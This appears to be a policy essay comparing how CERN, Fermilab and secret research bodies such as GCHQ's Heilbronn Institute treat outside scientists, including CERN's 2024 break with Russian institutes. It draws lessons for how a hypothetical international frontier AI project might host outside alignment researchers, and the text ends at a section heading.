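
CERN's founding Convention obliges it to publish the results of its work or make them generally available, as CERN reminds its partners in the 2008 General Conditions. The 2020 edition also requires each collaboration to publish its results, including data where applicable, and make them open to the public.

A collaboration must tell CERN in writing about forthcoming papers, but the Conditions give CERN no power to block publication. When several institutions produce a result together, each must approve its publication and may not refuse unreasonably.

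Publication also lets other physicists check the work. CMS reported an unexpected surplus of collisions near the energy at which top quarks begin to appear in pairs. ATLAS then looked in its own data and found a surplus too, according to KEK. The two collaborations built different detectors, so a fault in one is unlikely to explain both results.

Members of a collaboration can use its data before publication. All ATLAS physicists can analyse the experiment's data, in working groups on particular topics, and a university that built one small component has access to the same data as a national laboratory that built a large part of the detector. Under the 2008 Conditions, institutions may use the data and knowledge from an experiment for their own scientific, non-military purposes, and CERN offers them beams, floor space and basic computing free of charge. The 2020 edition lists the same services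 but omits the words "free of charge".

The 2020 edition also widens institutions' free licence to use one another's inventions, which now covers their own scientific work as well as the experiment.

Sharing the data with everyone costs CERN little, and in one respect saves it money. ATLAS manages over a million terabytes of data and runs almost a million processor cores at once, at sites in many countries (ATLAS Collaboration, 2025, *The environmental impact, carbon emissions and sustainability of computing in the ATLAS experiment*). CERN would need a much larger computing centre if it did all of this storage and computing itself.

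Nothing is lost when a university has a copy of the data. The data have no obvious military or commercial value, and people who don't know the detector well would struggle to make sense of them. Governments therefore give up almost nothing by promising to use them only for peaceful science. Physicists within the collaboration compete, but they have little reason to keep data from one another, because every author will sign the paper whoever gets the result first.

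An AI project could not freely share a frontier model's weights, and nobody could easily check a promise to use them only for research. A project that wanted to share as much as possible would still have to withhold the weights and share what its researchers learned instead.

Some of those findings would also be risky to publish. A description of how to get past a model's safeguards helps attackers until someone fixes the weakness, so an AI project could hardly accept CERN's duty to publish everything. But publications are a large part of what universities get in return for paying physicists to work at CERN, so universities would have less reason to send anyone to a project whose director could hold a paper back indefinitely. The project could limit delays to a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, and leave the decision to a panel that doesn't answer to the director.

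## How outside users have fared: histories and surveys

In the early 1970s, many physicists who did experiments at CERN thought of the laboratory as theirs but felt it treated them as customers. The historian Krige (1990), in *The relationship between CERN and its visitors in the 1970s*, studied the papers of an inquiry into their complaints. Visitors, as users were then called, disagreed with CERN mainly about who should build large equipment, how many staff should have permanent contracts, who made decisions, how much help visitors got with their work, and how much less they earned than staff.

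### Why the users grew restless

Outside users played a growing role in CERN's experiments for most of the 1960s. In 1961, five of the six teams doing electronic experiments at CERN's main accelerator consisted of CERN staff, apart from an occasional visitor. By mid-1969, only three of 22 teams were all staff, ten were mixed, and nine had no CERN staff.

Then, in 1971, the Member States decided to build a much more powerful accelerator, the Super Proton Synchrotron (SPS), in Geneva. It would make most of Europe's national accelerators obsolete, and Britain closed both of its own in 1977 and 1978. CERN's share of European spending on particle physics had already risen from 30 per cent in 1966 to 46 per cent in 1972. Physicists who disliked the way CERN ran things had fewer and fewer other places to work.

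Detectors were changing too. Many physicists had worked with bubble chambers, tanks of liquid in which particles leave trails of bubbles, and could study the photographs at home. But physicists had to be on site to assemble the newer electronic detectors and adjust them during a run. Users therefore spent weeks or months in Geneva alongside CERN's own physicists, and had plenty of time to compare conditions.

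In 1973, the European Committee for Future Accelerators (ECFA), which represents Europe's particle physicists, set up a working group under J. C. Gunn of Glasgow University. The group collected 25 written statements and reported in August 1974. Two physicists had already complained that CERN treated visitors as second-rate.

### Who built the equipment

One visitor told the inquiry that a senior CERN physicist had asked whether project leaders paid by CERN should control all the major experimental projects at the SPS. CERN's staff argued for this because they had the engineers to build large equipment and would be neutral, which mattered because physicists from every country would use the equipment for years.

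The national laboratories also had engineers. Together the laboratories employed about 4,500 people and spent 500 million francs a year, compared with 3,500 people and 570 million francs at CERN. They were about to lose their accelerators, and building detectors for CERN would help them survive. It would also let university physicists do more of their work near home.

Krige found no direct evidence of how CERN responded, but is sure it would not have cut back its own specialist groups to make room for the national laboratories. CERN had about 550 applied physicists and engineers, and its managers had to find them interesting work.

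This problem largely went away once detectors became so large and expensive that CERN needed other institutions to build parts of them. ATLAS and CMS now use this system of in-kind contributions. When a review committee surveyed users in the mid-1980s, the other four complaints came up again but this one did not.

Alignment researchers would not bring a project anything as tangible as a detector. If the project's own staff could do the same research, they might see outsiders as people who use up computing time. Outside researchers would probably be in a stronger position if the project relied on them for something specific, such as its tests for new models.

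### Permanent contracts

By the end of 1971, about 60 per cent of CERN's staff had indefinite contracts, much like university tenure. Many users wanted CERN to stop creating permanent posts. They argued that staff who never left were keeping the experience of working at Europe's best laboratory to themselves, at a time when in some countries only about one new PhD in ten could hope for a permanent job. Giorgio Salvini and Dick Harting of ECFA wrote that European physicists should spend part, but not all, of their lives at CERN.

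CERN replied that large projects could take five years or more, so some of the people on them had to stay. It also said it would lose good candidates if it offered less security than employers in the Member States.

The users lost this argument completely. CERN went on awarding indefinite contracts, and by 1987 91 per cent of its staff members had one.

An AI project would have the same reasons to keep experienced people. Its security officers would probably also prefer low turnover, because every researcher who leaves takes some knowledge of the project's systems with them.

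### Seats on committees

CERN had given outsiders seats on the committees that considered experiments, and always chose eminent outside physicists to chair them. But the committee preparing the SPS programme had nine visitors and 14 people from CERN, ten of whom were members because of their jobs there. The committee above it, which approved the experiments, had seven visitors and 15 people from CERN.

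The working group found that most visitors were satisfied with this once they understood how it worked. It recommended only that CERN keep the balance under review.

According to Krige, the committees caused so little trouble because they mostly confirmed what others had already settled. Wolfgang Paul, one of three senior physicists in the division responsible for electronic experiments, said in 1969 that committees rejected relatively few proposals. A substantial number never reached a committee, because the physicists proposing them dropped them after talking to him or his two colleagues.

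A 1980 review found that CERN refused 20 per cent of proposals, compared with 22 per cent at Brookhaven, near New York, 25 per cent at DESY in Hamburg and 30 per cent at the Stanford accelerator in California. CERN looks slightly more generous than the others, but refusal rates don't include proposals that senior staff talked people out of submitting.

Visitors won one clear victory, over who advised CERN on buying large computers. CERN's own staff had dominated the advisory group, and the new central computer was causing users a lot of trouble. In 1976, CERN replaced the group with a committee of four outside members, four CERN members and a secretary.

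Visitors also wanted a part in everyday decisions, such as which projects to back before anyone wrote a formal proposal. This was much harder to arrange, and in the 1980s users still complained that they had no say in long-term technical plans.

### Help with the work

In 1973, CERN gave its own groups about 50,000 francs a year per physicist and one technician for every two physicists. It lent visiting teams magnets, small computers and some engineering help, but expected them to bring most of their technicians and electronics from home.

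CERN groups and visiting groups both had to pay CERN's workshops. For CERN groups this was only bookkeeping, but visitors paid in Swiss francs, which were rising in value. Guy von Dardel, who became ECFA's chairman in 1975, asked why visitors should pay at all when their governments had already paid for the machines and the mechanics' salaries.

In 1976, CERN dropped a 10 per cent surcharge on what visiting teams took from its stores. It also promised to appoint someone to coordinate technical support. In return, it wanted to approve each collaboration's members and how they shared the costs before it approved their experiment. Some visitors resented this because CERN could now exclude a group that brought too little money.

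University physicists were short of time, and no change of policy could give them more. A married lecturer at Manchester wrote that he would have to divide his time about equally between the university and a distant laboratory, often day by day. He saw no way to continue this research once the accelerator at Daresbury in northern England closed. A CERN staff member pointed out that people with teaching duties could not take charge of any part of an experiment that needed continuous attention.

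Alignment researchers could avoid much of this by working remotely. But if the project required them to work on its premises for security reasons, it would be choosing people partly by how easily they could leave home.

### Pay

At first, pay seems to have mattered less than the other complaints. In a survey for the working group, 249 of about 900 visitors answered, and 130 of them reported particular problems living in Geneva. Housing came up 56 times and legal status in Switzerland 52 times, but salaries only 15 times.

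After CERN revised its salary scales in December 1974, the pay differences between its staff and outside physicists became much harder to ignore. A second ECFA group, under Michel Vivargent, reported in 1976 that physicists in the Member States earned between a quarter and a half of what CERN paid people in equivalent jobs. Even with allowances for living in Geneva, long-term visitors could not afford what the group considered a reasonable standard of living. The exact ratios are uncertain because the group had good figures for Britain but incomplete ones for the other countries.

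CERN's managers responded to the protests partly by holding back most of an 8.1 per cent cost-of-living rise for their own staff. This slightly narrowed the pay gap between staff and visitors but did not raise visitors' pay. CERN set its salaries by comparison with industry and other international organisations, while visitors' employers used the lower scales of universities and civil services, so only the visitors' own countries could do much about the difference.

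### Ten years later

CERN set up an Advisory Committee of CERN Users in 1978. In its first two years, it got visitors better short-term accommodation and satisfactory accident insurance, among other things. One member who left after those two years wrote that the committee could not solve some of the main difficulties, because small laboratories were so much weaker than CERN and had different interests.

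In the mid-1980s, a review committee led by the physicist Anatole Abragam sent a questionnaire to CERN's users, and a large majority responded. Respondents praised the experimental facilities and scientific environment. They also repeated four of the five old complaints, and said that technical support had fallen from good or even superb to "poor / unacceptable now". About half criticised CERN's pay.

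Krige concludes that the underlying conflict was about ownership and control, and would last as long as the laboratory. Users and staff both thought of CERN as their own laboratory, and the staff would take the blame if it failed. Krige's main source is an inquiry into complaints, and contented visitors would have had little reason to write to it. The later questionnaire is therefore better evidence that the resentment was widespread and lasting.

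### Lederman's complaint

American physicists had a similar argument ten years earlier. In 1963, Leon Lederman, an experimental physicist at Columbia University, called for a "truly national laboratory". *In Leon's company, it seemed that anything might be possible* (Quigg, 2020) describes his complaint that the powerful in-house groups at Berkeley, in California, and Brookhaven took all the best beam time and left scraps for physicists from Columbia and elsewhere. The new laboratory would exist mainly for visitors, though in-house physicists could still take part in experiments.

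Lederman was one of the visitors, so he was not a neutral witness. But Westfall writes in *The Site Contest for Fermilab* that many other young experimentalists felt the same way. They wanted anyone with a competitive proposal to have a right to access.

Berkeley expected to build and manage the next big accelerator. Its director, Edwin McMillan, objected to a national management body, which he thought would be hard to assemble and slow to agree. He also thought it unnecessary, because Berkeley could give outsiders wide access without one.

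He lost, partly because the accelerator would cost around $250 million, and leading physicists feared that Congress would not pay for it if their profession was divided. Twenty-five university presidents met in January 1965 to discuss how to run the accelerator. This led to the Universities Research Association, a group of universities that would manage the laboratory for the government. In December 1966, the government chose a site in Illinois for what became Fermilab, ahead of sites that Berkeley and Brookhaven had proposed.

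As at CERN, the users got what they wanted when someone needed them. Alignment researchers might have most influence over an international project before it starts, while governments still want respected scientists to support it. Once the project had its computers and staff, it could probably manage without the researchers' approval.

### What Fermilab tried

Robert Wilson, Fermilab's first director, set out to build a "User's Paradise". In *Building Fermilab*, written with Kolb, he recalls that no powerful in-house physicist was to have a research empire there. The laboratory would still need good physicists of its own to set up equipment and help with experiments, and it first estimated that they should do about a quarter of the experimental work.

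The users formed an organisation in 1968 that reported to the Universities Research Association instead of to Fermilab, so they could take a complaint past the director. Wilson appointed a separate committee to advise him on which experiments to accept. It had three members each from the East, the Midwest and the far West, and each group of three included a theorist and specialists in two different types of detector. When Wilson replaced members, he was careful to follow the users' and the committee's recommendations.

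He found all this "outrageously bureaucratic". He also tried letting any reputable physicist set up a small experiment in a vacant corner without asking permission, but soon had to give that up.

The buildings served users less well. To save money, Wilson put some experiments in pits lined with steel piling, which let in groundwater and had no toilets. The roof of another experimental hall leaked continuously. Still, Lederman and his colleagues discovered the bottom quark in one of those pits in 1977, and Lederman became Fermilab's director the following year.

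Wilson kept some of the biggest decisions for himself. Many users wanted to start work as soon as the accelerator reached its design energy, because they had students who needed results. He preferred to push on to higher energies, and says this did not make him popular. Even when users have a strong voice in an organisation, the director can still make the decisions they care about most.

The arrangement also hurt Fermilab's own physicists. Wilson had promised that they could spend up to half their time on research of their choice, but many were so busy building equipment that they did little or none. Wilson founded the laboratory, so his overall satisfaction with it is weak evidence. His account of the broken promises is more convincing because it reflects badly on him.

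### Deciding without a common employer

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina observed physicists at CERN for her book *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) and compared them with molecular biologists. The biologists mostly worked on projects that belonged to individual scientists. In the physics experiments, constant meetings and reports kept people informed of one another's work, and the collaboration as a whole took credit for the results.

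*Justification and Interlaced Knowledge at ATLAS, CERN* (2014), by Philipp Tuertscher, Raghu Garud and Arun Kumaraswamy, traces the design of the ATLAS detector over many years. Groups that favoured rival technologies had to defend their choices to physicists working on other parts of the detector. Through these arguments, the physicists learned enough about one another's parts to deal with problems that arose where the parts met.

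This worked without anyone having the power to dismiss anyone else, but people did need to see one another's designs and data. An AI project that kept its outside groups apart for security would lose much of the benefit. Both studies followed experiments that succeeded in building their detectors, so we can't learn from them how often collaborations of this kind fail.

### Surveys of today's users

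In the 1970s, an electronic experiment at CERN might have had about two dozen physicists. Collaborations have since grown so large that thousands of people sign each paper. One resulting worry, which is not among Krige's five, is how physicists can get credit for their own work. In October 2018, ECFA opened a survey of particle physicists about recognition in large collaborations.

The newest figures on users' living conditions come from a 2026 survey by the University of Geneva, part of CERN's five-yearly review of pay and conditions. According to the CERN Staff Association's *CERN Five-Yearly Review Survey*, the only associates it covered were those who spend more than half their time at CERN. Of these, 19 per cent took part, compared with 64 per cent of staff members and 46 per cent of graduates.

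The CERN Staff Association reported that 4.7 per cent of the users who answered did not have enough money for their basic needs and another 14.5 per cent had barely enough. It had first written that 19 per cent could not cover their basic needs, then published a correction. A clearer 19 per cent figure in the results is the share of users who strongly disagreed that their pay was enough to avoid financial stress and ensure a decent standard of living.

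So few people replied that the extent of hardship is hard to judge. About one in twenty long-term users cannot pay for basic needs if those who answered were typical, but the share is below 1 per cent if users replied at the same rate as other associates and everyone who cannot pay for basic needs answered. People who are short of money have more reason to fill in a survey about pay, though they may also have less time. The survey also left out everyone who comes to CERN for only a few weeks or months a year.

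The CERN Staff Association has an interest in the results. It told members in *Time to complete your survey!* that the data would support its demands to CERN's management and the Member States. That is no reason to distrust the numbers, but it may explain how the first version of the hardship figure came to be published.

CERN says it aims to offer associates conditions that take account of the highest cost of living in the area. The CERN Staff Association's *CERN's Five-Yearly Review* criticizes the lack of a clear mechanism for doing so. Such a mechanism is hard to imagine, since other institutions pay the users. The visitors of 1976 had the same problem.

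CERN can more easily improve the services it runs itself. Its *User Support and Experience Programme (USEP)* has its own budget for 2026 to 2029 and aims to help users during a long shutdown for work on the LHC and its detectors. By late 2026, it had kept a restaurant open an hour later three days a week, started a shuttle bus to the remote CMS site, and arranged food deliveries there. These changes help people who work late on the detectors, but they don't help users with rent in Geneva.

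Staff worry about their jobs too. In the Geneva survey, 73 per cent of staff linked CERN's contract policies with greater job insecurity. The CERN Staff Association reports that 82 per cent of graduates thought the policy made CERN less attractive. So some of what users dislike about their careers may come from the shortage of permanent jobs in particle physics and have little to do with who employs them.

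### Does the arrangement produce good science?

Physicists have made major discoveries at laboratories full of outside users, including that of the bottom quark at Fermilab, but they also made them at laboratories where in-house groups had the advantage. By the early 1960s, American physicists had found dozens of new particles and won Nobel Prizes for their work, and the largest proton accelerators had been built by turns at Berkeley and Brookhaven, the two laboratories Lederman was complaining about.

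Comparing two similar accelerators, one for users and one for an in-house team, would help show which arrangement produces better science, but no such pair has existed. Laboratories opened up to users in the same decades in which their machines became far more powerful, so better machines alone may explain any improvement in results.

That users kept coming is also weak evidence that they were satisfied. By 1970, 58 per cent of the European particle physicists not employed by CERN depended on it for their data. They may have disliked the workshops, the committees and the pay but kept coming because they had no better alternative.

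The histories are good evidence for the more modest claim that outsiders can do difficult technical work for decades at a laboratory that does not employ them, even while they resent how it treats them. When Fermilab's accelerator broke down in its early years, the staff preparing the experimental halls had to help repair it. Two physicists from the California Institute of Technology, Bob Walker and Alvin Tollestrup, took on the messy job of getting beams to their targets themselves. They finished their experiment successfully by 1974.

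When CERN first invited proposals for its main accelerator in 1959, outside physicists had few ideas and little or no equipment. During the 1960s, they trained on national accelerators in Europe and on machines in the United States, and by the 1970s they considered themselves the equals of CERN's staff. If an international project held all the frontier AI models, researchers outside it would need other models to learn on. Otherwise, after a few years, there might be hardly anyone outside the project skilled enough to be worth admitting.

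### When staff control what everyone needs

Visitors to CERN could be at a disadvantage even if the staff were fair. Staff were always there, knew the machines and could tell early which ideas were practical. Much of their advice was probably right, but giving it meant that they helped decide which visitors would compete with them for beam time.

In an AI project, computing time and early access to new models would be scarce in the same way, and staff would want both for their own work. The conflict of interest would also be worse. A physicist who fails to get beam time loses an experiment, but CERN has no reason to fear its results. An alignment researcher may be looking for faults in a model the staff have spent a year building. If a senior staff member told her informally that her test was impractical, she might drop it, and nobody else would ever know she had proposed it.

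Reserving a share of computing time for outside researchers would help, as would giving them seats on the committee that allocates it. But CERN's visitors had such seats, and many proposals never reached the committee. The project would also need to record the proposals that staff discouraged. Outside researchers should be able to appeal to the project's governing board, as Fermilab's users could go to the universities that ran the laboratory.

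Staff would also need some protected time for their own research. Wilson's physicists put up with losing theirs because they were building the most powerful accelerator in the world. Good AI researchers can usually find another job, so a project that expected them to spend all their time helping visitors would have trouble keeping them.

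## What happened when CERN cut ties with Russian institutes

In November 2024, CERN stopped working with institutes in Russia because of the Russian government's war on Ukraine, and several hundred physicists employed by those institutes lost their places. Russian physicists who worked for universities elsewhere could stay. This is the closest thing we have to an experiment, though an unplanned one, on a laboratory where access depends on the employer.

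### From suspension to expiry

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russia was an observer at CERN and Ukraine was an Associate Member State. According to T-invariant's *Political particle accelerator* (2024), Russia's observer status meant that it paid nothing into CERN's budget and had no vote, but could contribute money and equipment to the detectors and take part in the research.

On 8 March, the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutes. On 25 March, it stopped CERN from giving contracts of association to anyone new whose home institution was in Russia or Belarus, which had helped with the invasion. CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022) lists both measures and reports that existing users kept their status.

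In June 2022, the Council said it intended to end the cooperation agreements with both countries when the agreements expired in 2024. Such agreements normally run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives six months' notice (CERN, 2023), so the Council still had to vote to give notice. It did so on 15 December 2023.

Seventeen of the 23 Member States voted to end the agreements, according to The Geneva Observer's *The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia* (2024). Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained. The motion needed a two-thirds majority, or 16 votes, so two more abstentions would have defeated it. Council members often hinted to the outlet that they would vote as their governments instructed.

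Cooperation with Belarus ended on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November 2024, almost 33 months after the first resolution.

### The exception for Dubna

The Soviet bloc set up the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, north of Moscow, in the 1950s in response to CERN. JINR is an international organisation with its own agreement with CERN. In March 2022, the CERN Council suspended JINR's observer status too and ruled out new joint projects.

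In June 2024, the Council voted on whether to end that agreement as well. Thirteen Member States voted to end it, three fewer than required, according to Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024), a republished T-invariant article. Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* reports that many countries abstained and only Hungary clearly opposed ending it. Under this voting rule, abstaining had the same effect as voting to keep the agreement.

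A CERN spokesperson defended the exception by saying that several countries run the institute together, as they do CERN. Borys Grynyov, who represents Ukraine on the Council, replied that Russia dominates the institute and that some of its research has military uses. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine, CERN ceases cooperation with Russia* (2024) reports that Russia supplies nearly 80 per cent of the institute's budget and 93 per cent of its employees.

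The institute still had 305 users at the end of 2024. They can continue their existing work, but nobody new can join them, so their number should fall as people retire or change jobs.

If the agreement renewed on its usual terms, it will run until January 2030. The Council appears to have made no decision on Russia or Dubna since June 2024. CERN's *Two Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Session of the Council* (2026), the record of its June 2026 meeting, contains none. Ukraine sanctioned the Dubna institute in August 2025.

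### Who lost access and who kept it

The number of users at Russian institutes was already falling before the war. The figures below come from CERN's *Users by Institute and Nationality 2020* (2021), its brochures for the next two years, Tsesmelis's *CERN International Relations Update* (2024) and CERN's map of home institutions for 2024. The figures up to 2023 seem to count Dubna as part of Russia.

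| 31 December | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users at institutes in Russia, including Dubna | 1,021 | 971 | 873 | 779 | 305 |

The count fell by almost 200 users in 2022 and 2023, before CERN had ended anyone's contract. Some of this drop must be ordinary turnover, since institutes could no longer replace the people who left.

If Dubna also had about 305 users at the end of 2023, the other Russian institutes had about 474. That fits the estimate of some 500 affected scientists in The Moscow Times' *Some 500 Scientists to Be Impacted When Europe Lab CERN Cuts Russia Ties* (2024). By the last day, the number had fallen to nearly 350, according to Euromaidan Press' *CERN severs Russian science ties, three years after Ukraine invasion* (2024).

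About 90 scientists found jobs or other affiliations in Europe or the United States and could stay, a CERN press officer told Physics Today. That is 19 per cent of the 474, or about 13 per cent of the users those institutes probably had at the end of 2021.

Colleagues' help and CERN's needs both influenced who was among the 90. Colleagues had been helping people look for new employers since the invasion. Joachim Mnich, then CERN's research director, said they had identified a few dozen scientists who could not return to Russia or did not want to, some of whom had signed statements against the government. CERN also gave priority to people it needed to run the accelerator and the experiments. In August 2023, it told the Council that 55 of the Russian and Belarusian scientists were "mission critical", according to The Geneva Observer.

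The break hurt young physicists most. About 100 PhD students had to leave, though they kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses. One Russian scientist told T-invariant that people who had worked at CERN for many years would find jobs in Europe, but that young people in Russia had no prospects in the field. Students who had not yet joined an experiment had no contract to finish and few contacts abroad.

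### Money, equipment and unfinished work

Russian institutes were due to pay 2.3 million francs a year towards running the experiments and had promised equipment worth 50 million francs for upgrades to the accelerator and detectors. CERN and its partners have to cover both. The running costs are easy to absorb, since ATLAS alone spent more than six times as much on its shared costs in 2022. Replacing the equipment is harder, because someone has to build it as well as pay for it.

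Equipment and materials the Russians had already supplied stayed useful. One part of the CMS detector contains brass from more than a million old Soviet Navy shell casings, which arrived in 2002 and 2003.

Other institutions took over the Russian institutes' work. ATLAS physicists spent the notice period passing tasks and know-how to colleagues elsewhere in the collaboration, and other experiments and the accelerator teams did the same. Mnich thought the handover had succeeded in most cases but that science might suffer in a few. He was responsible for it, so one would expect him to sound fairly confident.

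CERN's annual figures give a rough idea of the effect. In 2025, the first full year without the Russian institutes, the LHC delivered as many proton collisions to ATLAS as in 2024 and beat its target. The total number of CERN users rose in both 2024 and 2025. ATLAS produced 74 papers in 2025, down from 127 the year before, and CMS produced 84, down from 109. But LHCb, another LHC experiment, produced more than the year before, and ATLAS produced only 57 in 2021, before the war. The number of papers varies too much from year to year to attribute the drop to the Russians' departure.

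CERN had plenty of time to prepare, and the loss was fairly small. At the end of 2021, about one in twelve CERN users was affiliated with an institute in Russia, including Dubna. American institutions have about twice that share, and CERN has never had to manage without them.

### Whose names go on the papers

Every paper the collaborations published listed its authors' institutions and thanked their funders. Long before the agreements expired, many physicists did not want their names beside Russian institutes that had publicly supported the invasion. But Russian colleagues had helped produce the results and, under the usual rules, had a right to sign the papers.

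The large LHC collaborations stopped publishing while they argued about this, although they seem to have gone on releasing preprints, the versions of papers that physicists circulate before a journal publishes them. They could hardly wait for the war to end, given CERN's duty to publish. Early in 2023, the boards of the four collaborations voted on three proposals. Parsamyan and Tessarotto (2023), in *Author list in publications*, set out the one with the most support:

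- Authors at Russian or Belarusian institutes, or at Dubna, sign with their names and their ORCID numbers, which identify individual researchers.
- In place of the institute's name, the paper has "Affiliated with an institute covered by a cooperation agreement with CERN", or a similar phrase for Dubna.
- The journal receives the full list of institutes but does not print it.
- The paper does not thank the Russian and Belarusian funding agencies or Dubna. They can ask the experiment for a certificate that confirms what they contributed.

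CERN's managers backed this solution and wanted its smaller experiments to adopt it too. Physicists and their institutes normally share credit for a paper. Under this solution, physicists could still show their papers to future employers, but the institutes that had paid them lost their public recognition.

Belle II, an experiment in Japan, removed every author's institution from its papers, according to Research Professional News' *A physics experiment in Japan is allowing Russian co-authorship by removing all institutional affiliations*. This treated all authors alike, but institutions outside Russia also lost recognition. The European Synchrotron Radiation Facility, a laboratory in France, went further and stopped allowing joint papers with authors at Russian institutes.

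### Excluding institutes without excluding a nationality

CERN already recorded each user's home institution, for which it now requires a signed declaration. It could therefore end contracts without asking anyone about their politics or judging their loyalty to their government. The rule also covered people of other nationalities at Russian institutes, who made up 84 of the 1,021 users there in 2020.

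The other 937 were Russian, so in practice the rule mostly affected Russians. But they could stay at CERN by moving to an institute outside Russia, which a ban on Russian nationals would have prevented, and about 90 did. I think this makes the rule workable, though it worked much better for physicists whom a Western university wanted to hire.

Deciding which institutions counted as Russian was harder. Some physicists proposed an "International Laboratory of Elementary Particle Physics" with branches in countries such as Armenia, Turkey and South Africa. Russian scientists could have joined it and kept working at CERN under a neutral name. Others thought Dubna could serve the same purpose, but CERN banned new users from Dubna. Without that ban, an institute in Moscow could have got round the rule with some paperwork.

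A person's employer is also poor evidence of whether they are a security risk. A physicist who moves from Moscow to Hamburg may still have parents in Moscow, whom the Russian government can threaten as easily as before. CERN had little reason to care about this, but a frontier AI project would have to, and might therefore need to judge individuals, which CERN's rule had allowed CERN to avoid.

### When an employer's government decides

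Hundreds of Russian physicists who worked with CERN signed an open letter against the invasion. Those who stayed at Russian institutes still lost their access, as did any colleagues there who supported the war. CERN's Council may have given more weight to what their employers said. Anatoly Romanyuk, who led a Russian group on ATLAS, told T-invariant that politicians on the Council took very seriously a letter from Russian university rectors supporting the war, although everyone knew how signatures on such letters were collected.

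Pressure came from Russia too. Mikhail Kovalchuk, who heads the Kurchatov Institute, a large state research centre, forbade staff there and at affiliated institutes from taking a post at Dubna in order to keep working at CERN. He called the break a gift to Russia because it would bring trained people home. A decision by either side could end these physicists' access to CERN, and they had no vote in those decisions.

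A contract with a different employer would have protected the affected scientists. CERN kept up relations with scientists of Russian nationality "otherwise affiliated with CERN", which presumably includes its own staff. Working for the host laboratory is therefore safer for a researcher whose government may fall out with the other governments involved. An AI project that used CERN's model could offer such researchers a temporary post while they look for another employer, provided its security officers still trusted them.

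The risk to users depends on politics as well as on the rule. CERN had broken off cooperation with a country only once before, with Yugoslavia during the Bosnian war, when a United Nations embargo was in force. It did not do so after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

Science4Peace, a group of physicists who campaigned against the decision, questioned whether countries such as China would still invest in projects that might later exclude them. So far there is little sign that the decision has deterred them. The number of users at Chinese institutions rose from 414 at the end of 2023 to 472 a year later. But most of these physicists belong to collaborations that their institutions joined years ago, so a better test will be whether China helps pay for CERN's next big machine.

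### What the break can't tell us about secrets

After the vote in December 2023, CERN let users at Russian institutes keep working for almost another year, and then let their PhD students use its data for a further year. This was humane, and it was safe because CERN's data is harmless. If a frontier AI project gave researchers from a hostile state the same notice, those researchers would have a year to copy whatever they could access.

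Grynyov told *The Times* in June 2024 that cooperation with Dubna gave Russian spies a "backdoor" to the latest advances in science. CERN replied only that it was a peaceful and transparent organisation.

*Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe* (Hryn'ova, 2026) makes the most detailed case against the institute. Hryn'ova, an ATLAS physicist from Ukraine, used the institute's published research plans, company news and sanctions databases to trace its links with arms makers. The town of Dubna is also home to the design bureau and factory behind several Russian cruise missiles, and Hryn'ova argues that the institute trains people for such companies and shares technology with them. These links make it plausible that skills learned at CERN have been useful to the arms industry, but they are not evidence that any particular knowledge from CERN was used in a missile.

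CERN also could not take back physicists' skills. A physicist whose computing account it closed still knew how to build a detector. An alignment researcher who left a frontier project would remember how its models were trained, and might know where its safeguards were weak. Ending her access would protect the weights only if she had never been able to copy them.

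## University scientists inside secret laboratories

CERN could give its Russian users almost a year's notice because it had no secrets for them to take. Other institutions do have secrets and still let in scientists who work elsewhere. In Britain, university mathematicians spend half their time on research for GCHQ, the intelligence agency that intercepts communications and breaks codes. In California, academics do experiments with a giant laser inside a nuclear weapons laboratory. JASON, a group of American academics, has advised the US government on technical questions since 1960, and much of what its members read and write is secret.

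These arrangements have lasted for years, so having an outside employer can't rule a scientist out of secret work altogether. But they treat the outsider in quite different ways:

| | Heilbronn fellows (GCHQ) | Academic users of the National Ignition Facility | JASON members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | A partner university | Their own university | Mostly universities; JASON work is paid consultancy |
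| Vetting | Full security clearance; UK nationals only | Identity documents and site approval; foreigners can apply | Top-secret clearance |
| Place of work | Secure rooms for the secret half, anywhere for the rest | The laser site, and their own desks for analysis | A secure building in La Jolla, California |
| What they can touch | Secret problems that GCHQ wants solved | Unclassified experiments and data | Secret briefings and documents |
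| What they may publish | Their open research | Basic science from their own experiments | Unclassified reports, unless the government withholds them |

### Half the week for GCHQ

GCHQ set up the Heilbronn Institute for Mathematical Research in 2005. The institute has around 50 research fellows at a time, according to its 2025 notice for applicants, *Heilbronn Research Fellowships in Pure Mathematics, Data Science, and Quantum Computing*. The next fellows will work for the University of Bristol, Imperial College London, King's College London or the University of Manchester. They will have three-year contracts much like those of other externally funded university researchers, and will earn between £46,982 and £53,753 a year, plus a London allowance where it applies.

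A fellow spends half her time on research of her own choice, which she can do at home and publish in the usual way, and the other half on secret research for GCHQ. GCHQ and the head of the institute decide what the secret programme will cover, and fellows join one or more of its projects. They must do this work in secure rooms near their university, and the institute owns whatever they invent there. They may not discuss the work anywhere else, even in general terms, without GCHQ's explicit permission.

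Every fellow must hold Developed Vetting, Britain's most thorough standard clearance, throughout the fellowship, and may not travel to certain countries. Only British nationals who live in the UK can apply, though they may hold a second nationality. These rules exclude the Italian physicist and the Indian postdoc from the earlier sections.

If a Heilbronn fellow loses her clearance, the university and the institute can end her fellowship. A fellow who falls out with GCHQ could therefore lose the open half of her job as well as the secret half. Her university protects her much less than a CERN user's home institution, which still employs the user if CERN dismisses her. Clearance can also be a condition of jobs that lead to a permanent post. The Heilbronn Institute's *Heilbronn Prize Fellow in Bath* (2025) advertises a job at the University of Bath that leads to a permanent lectureship. For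 the first three years the fellow spends half her research time on secret work, and holding a clearance is a condition of employment.

The university gives a fellow an ordinary academic life. She has a desk in the department, goes to its seminars and keeps publishing, so she can apply for other academic jobs when her three years are up. An AI project could offer something similar by letting researchers spend half their time on the project's newest model and half on work they can publish, using models that anyone can download. This might attract good people who would never agree to leave academic life for three years.

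The weakness of this arrangement is that researchers can't forget what they learned in secret when they return to their open work. This may not matter much for a number theorist, since GCHQ's problems may have little to do with the theorems she publishes. But an alignment researcher would probably study the same questions in her secret and published work. If she learned inside the project that a certain test for deception doesn't work on the newest model, she could hardly go on recommending it in her papers, and a careful reader might notice that she had stopped.

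### A weapons laser with outside users

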